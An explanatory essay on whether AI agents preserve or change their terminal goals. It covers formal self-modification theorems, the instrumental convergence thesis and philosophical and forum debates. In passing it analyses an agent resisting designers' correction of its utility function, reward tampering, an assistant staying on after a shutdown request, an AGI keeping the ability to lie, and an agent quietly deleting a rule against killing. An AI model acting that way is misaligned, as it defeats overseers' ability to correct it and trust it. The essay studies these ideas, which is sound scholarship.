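The ignorant agent also judges by its present goals, but this doesn't protect them. Suppose it is choosing between moving a knight, and moving the knight while erasing the part of its code that handles endgames. It assumes that it will go on playing as it does now either way, so it gives both options the same value. Everitt and colleagues prove that this indifference is general. Such an agent may damage its own goals by accident, much as the Mars rover in their example damages its computer by driving into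 a rock.

Their main theorem is that if the realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later gives itself will also act optimally by its original utility function. The proof goes one step at a time. Suppose the agent has acted optimally so far, and some successor policy would do worse than the original policy, by the original utility function, after a possible next observation. The model gives every observation some chance of occurring, so choosing that successor would lower the expected utility now. An agent that acts optimally won't choose it, so the next policy will also act optimally, and the same reasoning applies to each policy after that.

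This result is stronger than Hibbard's because it holds however the agent breaks ties. But strictly, it protects the agent's behaviour rather than its goal. The agent could rewrite itself to run faster, or even adopt a different utility function, as long as its choices were equally good by the original function in every situation it would actually reach. The theorem would still hold if the new policy were terrible in other situations.

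Everitt and colleagues admit that the good performance of realistic agents is "nearly tautological", since these agents are defined as maximising the measure of performance. The two conditions in the definition are more informative. An agent has to foresee how an edit would change its later behaviour, which the ignorant agent doesn't do, and it has to score the results by its present utility function, which the hedonistic agent doesn't do. The theorem doesn't show that AI developers will build realistic agents or that rationality requires an agent to be one, and critics who raise the timing problem deny the latter.

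Even with both conditions in place, success brings problems of its own:

- If the designers specify the first utility function wrongly, the agent will resist their attempts to correct it.
- If they intend the utility function to change as the agent learns what people value, the agent may want to turn itself into one that has stopped learning.
- If they make the agent try unfamiliar things so that it learns about the world, it may remove that habit, because exploring usually lowers expected utility.

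The result also applies only to edits to the utility function. The chess agent might leave its goal unchanged and tamper with the chessboard program to get the reward for winning without winning.

### Where goal conflict comes in

Neither proof refers to goal conflict. Both are about whether an agent would replace its single utility function, and it doesn't matter whether that function rewards one thing or many conflicting things.

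The agent has already dealt with any conflict between its goals by the time the proofs begin. Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), a talk on Omohundro's paper, gives the example of a system that should play both chess and checkers. Before each action, the system has to decide how much weight to give each game, and a utility function can record those weights. If a game of chess is worth 7 points and a game of checkers 3, the agent plays chess when it has time for only one. But it has no reason to delete the 3 points for checkers, because on some days nobody may want to play chess.

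So on the standard account, a terminal goal that constantly obstructs the agent's other goals will often lose, but the agent will keep it.

The theorem gives an agent reason to keep a goal only to the extent that losing it would lead to worse choices. A realistic agent would therefore not object to deleting a goal of happiness that never affected its choices, although the first commenter expected that kind of goal to last longest.

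### When an agent gains by changing its goals

According to Miller and colleagues, Omohundro describes three situations in which an agent would want to modify its utility function. The agent might care what form the function takes. Storing the function might take a lot of resources. Or the agent might get a better outcome by changing the function and letting an opponent see the change. For example, it could give itself a desire for revenge, even when revenge would leave it worse off, so that an opponent who believed in that desire would be less willing to attack.

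Bostrom lists similar exceptions. An agent may change its final goals to signal something to others, to satisfy or frustrate other agents' preferences about its goals, to fulfil a final goal about what kind of goals to have, or to save storage space.

These exceptions don't contradict the theorems, whose assumptions rule them out. Everitt and colleagues assume that the utility function doesn't depend on edits, so their agent can't have a preference about its own goals. They also assume that what the agent observes next doesn't depend on its edits, so nobody can treat it better for having changed. Hibbard gets the same effect by assuming that the environment can't read the agent's program. He also leaves the agent's physical implementation out of the model, so storage uses no resources.

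Miller and colleagues give three conditions that probably account for most cases in which an AGI would want to change its utility function:

1. It expects to do better, by its old utility function, if it makes the change.
2. It cares about how other agents will interact with it.
3. Other agents can observe its utility function, at least partly.

Condition 1 is the standard account applied to an unusual case. The other two conditions explain how a change of goals could be worthwhile when judged by the agent's present goals, since better treatment from others can make up for what an agent normally loses by giving its future self different goals.

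One of their examples is a game with Alice, who can play Nice or Mean. The AGI promises to reward her for playing Nice, but once she has done so, it gains nothing by rewarding her. Alice knows this, so she plays Mean. Suppose, for illustration, that the AGI gains 10 if Alice plays Nice and nothing if she plays Mean, and that it loses 3 by giving the reward. If it visibly gives itself a penalty of 5 for breaking a promise, it will prefer to give the reward. Alice can then trust it and plays Nice, and the AGI ends up with 7 by its original measure instead of nothing.

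An agent can have good reason to make a change that looks bad by its later goals. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maximiser that expects to meet agents who will want to hurt it. It openly changes its utility function so that green paperclips cause it enormous harm, and its enemies then make as many green paperclips as they can. An agent that judged changes by its later goals would never make this one, since by those goals the result is a disaster. The maximiser makes it because its original goal was more paperclips, and its enemies are now producing them.

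An agent wouldn't necessarily want to make itself honest about everything. In another of their examples, an AGI has to defend a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker who knows the castle is strong will leave, one who knows it is weak will destroy it, and one who can't tell will only raid the fields. An AGI that can't lie will say so when the castle is strong, so its silence will reveal when the castle is weak. Suppose the AGI loses 10 if the fields are raided and 100 if the castle is destroyed. An AGI known to be capable of lying is always raided, so it loses 10. One that can't lie loses the castle half the time, for an expected loss of 50.

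How much an agent's goals change may therefore depend more on the other agents around it than on the goals themselves. An AGI that is by far the most powerful agent around has no reason to change its goals for anyone else's benefit. One with a few powerful neighbours will probably make some changes. Miller and colleagues also consider a world in which many equally advanced AGIs compete for scarce resources and any slight disadvantage is fatal. They argue that the survivors would give up almost all of their original goals in favour of whichever goals best influenced other agents, unless the AGIs managed to agree on a limit.

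An agent that judges changes by its present goals protects only the goals it has at the time. Miller and colleagues show this with a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser that form an alliance and change their utility functions to weight the two products equally. They then meet a third AGI, which loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips and threatens war unless they adopt its goals.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the paperclip maximiser would make 100 paperclips alone and expects the alliance to produce 150 paperclips and 150 thumbtacks. It joins because it expects more paperclips that way. War with the third AGI would leave 60 of each, while giving in would lead to 200 thumbtacks and no paperclips. The allies now score each outcome by the average of the two counts, which gives 60 for war and 100 for giving in, so they give in. An agent that still counted only paperclips would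 have chosen war, because 60 paperclips is better than none. Each change passed the test of the agent's goals at the time, but the agent now counts paperclips as bad, even though it was built to make them.

To prevent this, the paperclip maximiser could have included in its first edit a rule to refuse any later change that made things worse by its original utility function. Miller and colleagues think an agent might do this every time it modified itself. Its original goal would then still limit later changes, even after the agent had come to want other things too.

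### The green and blue paperclip makers

The first commenter asked the others about a similar case under *Problems with Robin Hanson's Quillette Article On AI*. An AI that makes green paperclips has taken over its planet. It meets an AI from another planet that makes blue paperclips, had a head start, and is far more powerful. The blue one could convert the green one by force, but that would take a lot of resources, so it asks the green one to convert itself. The commenter's question was when the green one should agree.

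An agent that cares only about green paperclips and judges by its present goals should agree to a change to its goals only if that leads to more green paperclips. Suppose the available resources would make a million paperclips, a fight would waste a tenth of those resources, and the agent has a 1% chance of winning. The winner would use all the remaining resources.

| What the green one does | Expected green paperclips | Expected blue paperclips |
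|---|---|---|
| Refuses and fights | 9,000 | 891,000 |
| Converts for nothing | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| Converts in return for 20,000 green paperclips | 20,000 | 980,000 |

The green agent should refuse to convert for nothing, even though it would almost certainly lose a fight. But fighting would be wasteful, so both agents do better with a deal in which the green agent converts and receives between 9,000 and 109,000 green paperclips. Such a deal meets all three of Miller and colleagues' conditions, as long as the blue agent can check that the conversion is real.

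The first commenter thought the green agent would agree to convert if it valued "utility-maximization" in general more than green paperclips, because its utility would be far more likely to be high afterward. In the table, the agent would then be comparing the million blue paperclips it would enjoy as a convert with the 9,000 green ones it expects from fighting, and so judging the change by its later goals. An agent could reach the same answer by its present goals if its utility function already rewarded having a well-satisfied utility function of any kind, but then making green paperclips would never have been its only terminal goal.

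The commenter also suggested that the green agent might decide that it truly valued paperclips, and that blue ones weren't so bad. The second commenter said that if the agent agreed to convert, it had never cared about the colour. It had been making green paperclips for some incidental reason, perhaps because they were easier to make, and its terminal goal had not changed. Such an agent would compare 900,000 paperclips after a fight with a million after converting, and would convert without asking for anything. The two commenters agree about what the agent would do, but disagree about whether to call this a change of terminal goal.

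The second commenter went further, arguing that if an agent is willing to shift a terminal goal, "then it wasn't my actual terminal goal to begin with". The last row of the table is a counterexample. The green agent there cares only about green paperclips, and it gives up that goal because doing so produces more of them. The second commenter also thought that two agents with completely incompatible goals could not cooperate, since neither would settle for yellow paperclips. But they don't need to compromise on colour to cooperate, because both lose by fighting.

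The first commenter believed that if the agent that wants blue paperclips were powerful enough, the one that wants green paperclips would have no very good reason to refuse. That is true if the green one has no chance of winning, since it then gets no green paperclips whether it agrees or refuses. But it would also have no reason to agree, and the offer of a single green paperclip would be enough to decide its choice.

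Any such deal has the same problem as the promise to Alice. Once the green one has converted, neither wants green paperclips, so neither will make the 20,000. If the blue one makes them first, the green one can take them and still refuse to convert. They could solve this by changing their utility functions together, as the paperclip and thumbtack maximisers do, but then the blue one would have to start wanting some green paperclips.

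## The case that rationality does not require keeping a goal

In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025), the philosophers Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler reject the standard view that an agent makes a mistake if it drops its goal and gets nothing in return. The paper is about the *instrumental convergence thesis*, the claim that a superintelligent AI would pursue certain intermediate goals, such as acquiring resources, whatever it ultimately wanted. Lists of these intermediate goals usually include goal preservation. The philosophers argue that they shouldn't, because an agent that abandons a goal doesn't, by doing so, fail to take a required means to any goal it has. It can do everything the goal calls for until it drops the goal, and after that it can't neglect a goal it no longer has.

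(The name comes from the idea that there is no time at which the agent goes wrong. Southan later said that it was a relic of an earlier draft and not the best description of the published argument.)

The paper claims only that an agent that dropped its goals would not be irrational in one particular sense. It doesn't predict that AI systems will drop their goals or recommend that they do.

### What rationality asks of an agent with a goal

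That sense is *means-rationality*, adopting suitable means to one's ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it instrumental rationality. *Ends-rationality* is choosing one's ends on the basis of reasons. Someone who wants to visit every car park in the country and buys a good map is means-rational. They are also ends-rational only if they have some reason to want to see the car parks.

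An ends-rational agent could give up a goal if it discovered that its reasons for having it were bad. Southan, Ward and Semler set that possibility aside because people who believe in instrumental convergence usually also believe the orthogonality thesis, on which a very intelligent agent could have almost any final goal. People who hold both views can't assume that the agent's goals would respond to reasons, so they have to show that means-rationality alone requires it to keep them.

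Philosophers disagree about what means-rationality requires. Let $E$ stand for intending some end, $B$ for believing that a certain means is necessary for it, $M$ for intending that means, and $O$ for "rationality requires that". The two main readings are

$$\text{narrow scope: } (E \land B) \rightarrow O(M) \qquad\qquad \text{wide scope: } O\big((E \land B) \rightarrow M\big)$$

Suppose a woman intends to catch the 6 a.m. train and believes she must set an alarm to catch it, but doesn't intend to set one. On the narrow-scope reading, rationality requires her to intend to set the alarm. On the wide-scope reading, it requires only that she stop combining these three attitudes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* lists three ways to do that. She can intend the means (setting the alarm), drop the end (by deciding to take a later train), or give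 up the belief that the means is necessary (by persuading herself that she will wake up anyway). One objection to the wide-scope reading is that it treats all three as equally good, when giving up the belief seems less rational than the other two.

The wide-scope reading fits the timing argument well, because dropping the goal is one way to comply. The narrow-scope reading fits less well, but its requirement that she intend to set the alarm applies only while she intends to catch the train. Neither reading separately requires her to keep the goal, so critics of the paper try to derive that requirement by counting the goal itself among the means.

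### Ronya drops her goal

Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever somebody offers it to her. On Monday night she considers whether to keep this goal and decides to abandon it. On Tuesday a friend offers her cake and she declines.

On Monday nobody offered her any cake, so she didn't pass any up. On Tuesday she turned cake down, but by then she no longer had the goal of eating it.

One critic objected that Ronya could anticipate on Monday what would happen on Tuesday. If she wants to minimise the number of times she is offered cake and doesn't eat it, she should see that dropping the goal will increase that number. Southan replied that she has zero failures either way, because not eating cake after she drops the goal is a failure by "the goal" but not by "her goal", since she no longer has it.

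| What counts as a failure | Failures if she keeps the goal | Failures if she drops it |
|---|---|---|
| Declining cake | 0 | 1 |
| Declining cake while she has the goal of eating it | 0 | 0 |

Southan claims only that abandoning a goal leaves nothing unsatisfied, whether or not Ronya gains anything by abandoning hers. The bottom row therefore differs from judging by later goals, which would make an agent want to give itself a goal that was very easy to satisfy.

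The bottom row also can't be a score that Ronya tries to keep low. Suppose there is a 10% chance that she will be too ill to eat cake on Tuesday. Keeping the goal then leads to an expected 0.1 failures and dropping it to none, so she would have to drop it, along with almost every other goal that might go wrong. If she counted successes instead, keeping the goal would give her an expected 0.9 and dropping it none, so she would have to keep it. The argument works only if the row lists her mistakes, where a mistake means having a goal and neglecting the means to it.

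Southan seems to intend this, since he says the argument is not about any particular utility function. If so, the argument doesn't contradict the proofs behind the standard account, which are about agents that maximise expected utility according to their present goals. The dispute is about whether a rational agent must do this.

### Marian and the button

The best-developed objection uses a simplified version of one of the paper's examples. Marian has the goal of painting a certain wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose this goal overnight and never finish the wall. She knows this and doesn't press the button.

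According to the paper, Marian is never means-irrational. On the first day she has the goal and she paints. On the second day she doesn't paint, but she no longer has the goal.

The critic replied that Marian goes wrong when she decides not to press the button. At that moment she still wants the wall to be blue, and she can see that keeping this goal is a necessary means to achieving it, but she decides not to keep it. The paper calls this kind of objection the *delay objection*.

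A requirement proposed by the philosopher John Broome, which *An alternative norm of intention consistency* reproduces, helps to locate the mistake. Roughly, rationality requires you to intend a means at time $t$ if three things are true at $t$:

- you intend the end;
- you believe that the end won't come about without the means;
- you believe that the means won't come about unless you intend it then.

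Suppose $t$ is the moment on the first day when Marian declines. She intends the wall to be blue. She believes that it won't be blue unless she presses the button, and that she won't press it unless she intends to. Rationality therefore requires her to intend to press it. She doesn't intend to, so she already violates the requirement, whatever happens on the second day.

Ronya may be in a better position. If she loses her goal in the same instant that she decides to drop it, she never has the goal without intending to keep it. Broome's requirement covers only single moments, so it doesn't forbid her from going directly from one coherent state to another. The timing argument is therefore more convincing for an agent that drops a goal outright than for one that still has a goal it doesn't intend to keep. An agent that rewrites its own code is probably more like Marian, because at least in the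 formal models, it picks its next utility function while it still has the old one.

Southan, Ward and Semler anticipated the delay objection. They accept that it is normally irrational to deprive yourself now of means you will need later, so Marian would be making a mistake if she poured her paint down the drain on the first day. But they make an exception when what she gives up is the goal itself. Without paint, she would still want the wall to be blue on the second day but be unable to paint it. If she drops the goal instead, the wall stays unpainted only after she has stopped caring about it, so she never fails at a goal that she has at the time.

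The critic answered that agents are means-irrational when they don't take the necessary means to their goals, and Marian doesn't take them on the first day. Failing to achieve a goal doesn't make an agent means-irrational, since people can take all the right means and still fail through bad luck, or succeed through good luck after neglecting them.

The critic seems to be right about this, and the paper's reply would also excuse too much. Suppose a dying man wants his daughter to inherit his house, and knows she will get it only if he signs a will today. He doesn't sign, and he dies that night. A month later the house goes to somebody else. He too set himself up to fail at a goal he would no longer have when he failed, but he plainly neglected a necessary means. If a defender says he failed when his last chance to sign the will passed, then Marian failed when her last chance to press the button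 passed. A defender could also limit the exception to agents who outlive their goals, but would need to explain why that makes a difference.

### Short-sighted agents

Several critics thought the paper described an extremely short-sighted agent, like one that wants only to make a paperclip today. One critic argued that planning even two steps ahead would normally give an agent a reason to keep its goal.

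That critic also found an exception. Suppose an agent's goal is to make paperclips and not kill anyone, and its best plan is to collect materials in the first step and make paperclips in the second. During the first step, it could delete the part of its goal about not killing anyone. As long as killing people wouldn't get it more paperclips in the second step, it would still act exactly as it would have without the change. So although this agent isn't completely short-sighted and judges by its present goals, it has no reason to keep an important part of them. It would have a reason if it planned far enough ahead to reach a situation where killing people would get it more paperclips.

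Southan replied that short-sightedness is irrelevant, because an agent can look as far ahead as it likes, foresee that it will no longer have its present goal, and regard failure at that goal as unimportant after that point.

Another participant tried to clarify this using the two conditions from Everitt and colleagues, that an agent foresees the effects of an edit and that it judges them by its present goals. An agent content to change its goal would have to fail one of these conditions. Southan at first said that he assumed neither failure. But an agent that ignores a future failure to achieve its goal because it will have lost the goal by then does not seem to be judging that part of the future by its present goal. Southan conceded that this might be a version of failing the second condition, though he had understood that failure more strictly.

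If it is, the timing argument depends on the claim that means-rationality doesn't determine which goals an agent should use to evaluate the future. This would be a more modest result, and easier to defend. An agent needs some way to evaluate its options, but "take suitable means to your ends" doesn't specify whether "your ends" includes the ones you are about to lose.

### Goals without desires

Another objection was that the paper's agents have goals without wanting anything. If a man tells his boss that his goal is to finish a report, but he has no desire to finish it, he is closer to lying than to having a goal. On this view, having a goal means having some mechanism that steers decisions towards achieving it. If the agent abandoned the goal, it would not be achieved, so the same mechanism would steer the agent away from abandoning it.

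Southan agreed that this was the right place to look for a challenge to the argument and said he was writing another paper about it. He defines a goal as an end that an agent intends to bring about.

This definition matters because people drop intentions freely. A woman who intends to see a film on Friday can change her mind on Thursday, and nobody would call her irrational. But she probably intended to see the film because she wanted an enjoyable evening, and she still wants one. It is much harder to imagine her deciding to stop wanting enjoyable evenings. Examples of people changing their plans are therefore little evidence that agents can rationally drop goals they value for their own sake.

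Southan answers that a superintelligence might not care about things the way humans do. It might feel no pleasure at all, and the instrumental convergence thesis is supposed to apply to it anyway. That is fair, but the critic's mechanism doesn't depend on feelings. A chess program presumably feels nothing about winning, but its search procedure still rejects moves that would make it lose.

### Other reasons to keep a goal

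Southan accepts that preserving a goal normally makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and so is usually the instrumentally rational thing to do. He denies only that an agent must do it. He also accepts that an agent could keep its goals for reasons that have nothing to do with means-rationality:

- Its programmers may have made the goal impossible to change.
- It may have moral beliefs. If Gandhi thinks killing is wrong, that gives him a reason to refuse the pill. But the instrumental convergence thesis is supposed to hold even if there are no moral truths, so its defenders can't rely on this.
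- It may have well-being. A person whose life would go worse without a goal makes a mistake about their own good by dropping it. An AI without well-being couldn't make that mistake.

One critic suggested another reason, that developers will probably build AI systems that judge the future by their present goals. Humans roughly do this, current AI systems seem to do it a bit, and nobody has a good plan for building very useful systems that don't. Southan found this plausible but pointed out that it is a narrower claim than Bostrom and Omohundro wanted, since they meant to cover almost any superintelligence, however alien.

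The narrower claim may be enough for people worried about the AI systems that companies will actually build. If a system tries to keep a bad goal, they would take little comfort in learning that it could have given the goal up without being irrational. But the narrower claim needs evidence about how developers train their systems and how those systems behave, which a definition of rationality can't provide.

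*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) criticises the self-preservation part of the instrumental convergence thesis. It points out that staying in existence can help an agent achieve one goal without helping it achieve its final goals as a whole. For example, an assistant might want to finish a report and also want to shut down when its user asks. Staying on after such a request would help with the report, but not with the assistant's goals as a whole. The argument for goal preservation has a similar gap. Keeping a goal helps the agent achieve that goal, but it might interfere with the others. An agent with a single utility function avoids the problem, because the function already weighs all its goals together.

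### Goals that change with understanding

Southan, Ward and Semler leave ends-rationality aside, but the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig makes it central in *Fully Autonomous AI* (2020). He objects to how engineers use the word "autonomy". They usually mean that a machine can operate without human guidance, and take for granted that its goal is fixed. Philosophers usually mean something stronger, the capacity to decide for oneself what one's goal will be.

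Most writers on the long-term risks of AI think that an artificial agent couldn't have this stronger kind of autonomy, because changing its final goal would be counterproductive by the standard of that goal. *Fully autonomous AI* argues that this view depends on questionable assumptions about what goals and values are, and that a general AI may well modify its final goal as its understanding of the world develops. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, a commentary on it from a computer scientist's perspective, summarises the proposed mechanism. An intelligent system would need a complex and nuanced understanding of its goals to change them, and its values would control the changes.

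Suppose developers give a system the final goal of making patients healthy, and at first it understands health as the absence of disease. It then learns that some patients would accept a shorter life in exchange for less pain. It might conclude that "healthy" was the wrong target and aim for something closer to "living as they would wish to". This edit looks counterproductive if the goal was always the absence of disease, but more like progress if the system started with a rough idea of what mattered and has now improved it.

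A defender of the standard account would say that the system's values were always its real terminal goals, and that "make patients healthy" was only its best guess at how to serve them. The system would then protect those values. Totschnig's position differs most from the standard account if the values can also change as the system learns, but then it is less clear what would control those changes. Even so, he is right that the standard account starts with an agent whose final goal is already precise enough to serve as a fixed measure. The commentary describes a similar gap between the abstract notion of a goal and the fixed, measurable quantity that AI systems often have instead.

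Totschnig's argument and the timing argument also apply to different agents. Totschnig's argument requires an agent that can recognise a better goal, while Southan, Ward and Semler allow for an agent that drops its goal for no good reason.

### How often an agent would want to keep its desires

An agent could be free to drop its goals and still be better off keeping them in most situations. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), Gallow investigates how likely this is for an agent whose desires are completely unknown.

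Gallow imagines a superintelligent utility maximiser called Sia and treats her utility function as a random draw from all possible desires. In this draw, every outcome has the same average score, scores are distributed symmetrically around that average, and the scores of any two outcomes are independent.

In a single choice between two actions, random desires are equally likely to favour either, even if one of the actions is "keep my desires". In decisions that unfold over several stages, though, Gallow finds a bias towards desire preservation, as Bostrom conjectured. A bias here means only that the odds are better than chance.

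Such a bias could arise in a simple invented case. If Sia keeps her desires today, she will choose tomorrow between outcomes $W_1$ and $W_2$. If she changes them, she will choose between $W_3$ and $W_4$, and she knows that her new desires would make her pick $W_3$. Keeping her desires therefore gets her whichever of $W_1$ and $W_2$ she now prefers, and changing them gets her $W_3$. If the scores all come from the same distribution, each of these three outcomes is equally likely to be her favourite, so there is a two-thirds chance that she should keep her desires.

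Gallow also gives a case where the agent should clearly let her goal change. Sia can repeatedly press one of two buttons, and her only goal is to press the left one as many times as possible. Pressing the left button changes her goal to pressing the right one as often as possible, and pressing the right button changes it back. If she starts pressing, she will alternate, so ten presses will include five on the left. To preserve her goal, she would have to avoid the left button, which would leave her with zero left presses.

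Gallow warns that something can be valuable to have without being rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help most people achieve their ends, but most don't try to become one, because it would take too much time and probably wouldn't work. Similarly, if Marian's button were a two-day walk away, going to press it might leave her no time to paint the wall.

Gallow assumes that Sia chooses by her present desires, so these results do not settle the dispute about the timing argument. They do show that even agents that choose this way would sometimes have good reason to change what they want. Gallow concludes that the biases give at best weak support to Bostrom's view that superintelligent machines would probably lead to an existential catastrophe.

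### Goals that conflict with nothing

If the timing argument is sound, it applies to every goal, including those that don't conflict with any others. Suppose an agent wants to be happy, to grow tomatoes and to learn Greek, and its wish for happiness never interferes with the other two. One night it drops that wish. The next day it isn't neglecting the means to any goal it still has, and it grows tomatoes and learns Greek as well as before. It has made no mistake about any of the three, so rationality didn't require it to keep them all just because they were compatible.

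A goal that is compatible with an agent's other goals but doesn't help achieve them may even be one of the easiest to drop, because the other goals give the agent no reason to keep it. If being happy made the agent a more patient gardener, by contrast, its goal of growing tomatoes would give it a reason to keep wanting happiness.

The first commenter in the LessWrong exchange said only that certain goals would *probably* end up terminal, which could be true even if rationality did not require keeping them. The no-conflict argument would then rest entirely on its assumption that goals stay in place by default, and whether they do depends on how a particular mind works.

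## What makes a goal terminal, and whether lasting is part of it

If "terminal" simply meant "lasting", it would be trivial that terminal goals stay in place. At least three accounts of the word are in use:

- A goal is terminal if the agent wants it for its own sake. This is the usual definition.
- A goal is terminal if it is among the goals the agent is least likely to change once it has them. This was the first commenter's suggestion.
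- A goal is more or less terminal depending on how many of the agent's other goals rely on it. This is close to the view of the AI researcher Richard Ngo, although he would rather do without the word.

These accounts classify the same goals differently. For example, a clerk might collect unusual paperclips for fun and want to stay alive only because she couldn't collect or enjoy anything if she were dead.

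| Her goal | Does she want it for its own sake? | Is it hard to change? | Do many of her other goals rely on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being happy | Yes | Yes | Yes, she pursues most of them for its sake |
| Collecting paperclips | Yes | No, she may be bored of it by spring | No |
| Staying alive | No | Yes, it helps with nearly anything she might want | Yes |
| Earning a wage | No | No, a lottery win would end it | Yes, it pays for them |

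Being happy is the only goal with a yes in every column, which may be why it seemed such a good example. The answers also depend on who has the goal. Everything else a paperclip maximiser does relies on wanting paperclips, and if the standard account is right, that goal is also hard to change.

The clerk's wish to stay alive is both instrumental and lasting. An instrumental desire can last for as long as its object remains useful. For example, a diabetic may want insulin every day for fifty years because it keeps her alive, but she would stop wanting it if a doctor cured her.

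An instrumental goal can outlast a terminal one. Suppose an instrumental goal has a 1% chance each year of ceasing to be useful, and a terminal goal, such as a taste, has a 10% chance each year of being lost. After twenty years, the instrumental goal has a $0.99^{20} \approx 82\%$ chance of surviving, and the terminal goal has a $0.9^{20} \approx 12\%$ chance.

### Swapping the labels

Self-preservation, truth-seeking, and gathering resources and power usually count as instrumental goals. The first commenter thought it would make more sense to swap the labels "instrumental" and "terminal", because an agent has reasons to keep goals that are so broadly useful but no such reason to keep wanting paperclips.

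But the commenter's reason for keeping these goals is that they are useful, which makes them instrumental. Imagine a paperclip maximiser that has used up all the metal it can reach except its own body, which would make another 1,000 paperclips. It will melt itself down if it wants to survive only in order to make paperclips, but it may not if it also wants survival as an end in itself. The swap loses this difference between the two agents, which the usual labels capture even if both agents have protected themselves equally fiercely for a thousand years.

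Treating paperclips as the instrumental goal is even less plausible than treating survival as the terminal one. An instrumental goal should serve the terminal goal, and making paperclips doesn't help the machine survive.

The commenter's second reason was that these goals are more likely to "already be there", or that an agent could work them out from basic principles. This is a good point about agents in general, since someone who knows only that an AI is very capable should think it more likely to want resources than paperclips. A participant in a discussion of Ngo's views similarly observed that competition pushes agents towards the same useful goals but leaves their final goals freer to vary. However, how common a goal is among agents is a separate question from why a particular agent has it.

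### "It was never terminal"

The second commenter makes the opposite claim, that a goal an agent would give up was never terminal. The green paperclip maker's deal showed that this is false if "terminal" means "wanted for its own sake". The second commenter could reply that "terminal" should have a stricter meaning, one that excludes any goal an agent would ever give up.

The stricter meaning makes goal preservation true by definition. Suppose a hospital has an AI whose goal is to keep patients healthy, and it rewrites itself to keep them cheerful instead. Under the stricter meaning, this isn't evidence against the claim that agents keep their terminal goals, because the rewrite proves that health was never the terminal goal. No behaviour could count against the claim, so the hospital can't use it to predict whether its AI will keep trying to keep patients healthy.

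The first commenter's definition has the same defect. If terminal goals are defined as the ones least likely to change, then observing that they rarely change tells us nothing new. The no-conflict argument makes a real prediction only when stated without the word "terminal", as the claim that compatible goals change less often than incompatible ones.

It can still be fair to say that an abandoned goal was never terminal, if evidence from before the change supports it. Suppose the green paperclip maker had always bought whichever colour of wire was cheapest, and green had always been cheapest. Then it probably never cared about green. But if it had been paying twice the price of blue wire to get green, it did care, and its later conversion to blue was a real change of goal.

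Without such evidence, it is too easy to find a deeper goal behind any change. When the first commenter pointed out that people wonder whether they would be happier with different goals, the second replied that these people were only adjusting their instrumental goals to serve happiness. A participant in another LessWrong discussion argued similarly that someone who runs an apple pie business probably wants money, status and the means to provide for a family, rather than pies for their own sake. Somebody else then asked whether those goals might also last only as long as they serve a deeper one. If every goal can be explained this way, no goal is terminal, and the claim that terminal goals are preserved applies to nothing.

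The first commenter disliked definitions that make terminal goals "absolute and permanent". They thought that if a sufficiently capable AI would never change its terminal goals, then people who think about changing theirs must be making an objective mistake. Never changing one's terminal goals would then be an objectively better goal to have, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a very intelligent agent could have almost any goal.

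This doesn't follow from the standard account, on which an agent doesn't need a separate goal of keeping its goals. But the argument does work against anyone who thinks that refusing to change is part of being rational or of having a terminal goal.

### Strategies that harden into goals

All of this depends on dividing an agent's goals into two kinds. Ngo thinks the distinction is confused, and uses an analogy from evolution to explain why.

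According to Ngo, there are no terminal genes, meaning genes that an organism passes on for their own sake, as opposed to instrumental genes, which help it reproduce. Plants almost never lose the genes for chlorophyll, and treating those genes as terminal gives a useful and correct prediction, that a plant's other genes will gradually evolve in whatever ways best help to pass them on. In Ngo's account, though, the chlorophyll genes last because they came early and later genes had to be compatible with them. Evolution could replace them, but it is very hard to find a replacement that doesn't break everything that now depends on them.

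Ngo thinks that human values work similarly. People start with a few early values and develop strategies for achieving them. These strategies become goals in their own right and lead to further strategies. A girl might study hard to please her parents, come to care about being good at mathematics, and at forty organise her life around a research problem her parents have never heard of. Ngo would describe her goals by which ones have power over others and which are easiest to replace, without calling any of them inherently terminal.

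This supports part of the no-conflict argument, since goals can last by being compatible with others. But the first commenter expects happiness to last because it is flexible enough to go with anything, while the chlorophyll genes are extremely specific and last because everything else adapted to them. On Ngo's picture, a narrow goal that an agent acquired early might be much harder to change than a vague one that nothing relies on.

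Some objections to the analogy were about biology. One critic said the payload is real, because a gene that could spread at the expense of the organism's other genes would do so, and some genes do. On this view, Ngo went wrong by looking for a goal in evolution as a whole rather than in individual genes, which behave as if they had goals.

Other critics thought hardening is less common than Ngo suggests. Many people work at a job for decades without growing to love it, while others love something the first time they try it, for no particular reason. Some goals also look terminal in the ordinary sense. A person who loves chocolate can learn that it is bad for them and still want it, while someone who eats spinach only for its health benefits should stop if it turns out to have none.

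Habits that outlive their purpose fit Ngo's picture better. Someone who grew up poor may learn to save every scrap of string and keep doing it after becoming rich. At some point the habit stops being a strategy for avoiding poverty, though it would be hard to say exactly when.

The most important objection for self-modification came from a critic who compared a mind to a company. The founders hire people to help them, and those people hire others, until there are six layers of middle management. The company usually fires staff who stop being useful, but some are hard to fire, and the staff may end up pushing the founders around. The critic agreed that minds often work like this, but asked: if the founders could prevent it by pressing a button, with no downside, shouldn't they?

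Evolution is unlikely to replace chlorophyll because evolution can't plan, and would have to find by chance a replacement that works with everything else. An agent that understood its own workings and could rewrite itself could replace an old goal and everything that depends on it in one edit, or stop a useful strategy from becoming a terminal goal in the first place. So a goal that many others depend on is probably much less protected in such an agent than in a person.

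Ngo answered that an agent can't create a new goal without making it terminal in some sense, just as a company can't hire people without giving them some influence over its culture. That might be true of an agent whose plans are so large that it must delegate some of the work to semi-independent parts of itself. The critics pointed out that agents often work out what to do directly from a goal, at least for small tasks, and asked why they couldn't do the same for large ones. Nobody in the discussion gave a detailed answer.

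### Whether an advanced AI needs a fixed goal

In *wrapper-minds are the enemy*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2022) objects to the picture of a superintelligence with one unchanging goal. A *wrapper-mind* is an agent that uses all its intelligence, however flexible, to pursue a goal that nothing it learns can alter. Human values do change, as when people come to love things they had never heard of, or lose and regain their faith. nostalgebraist argues that values must be open to revision, as beliefs are, if they are to be about anything in the world, and so questions why we should expect an advanced AI to have fixed ones.

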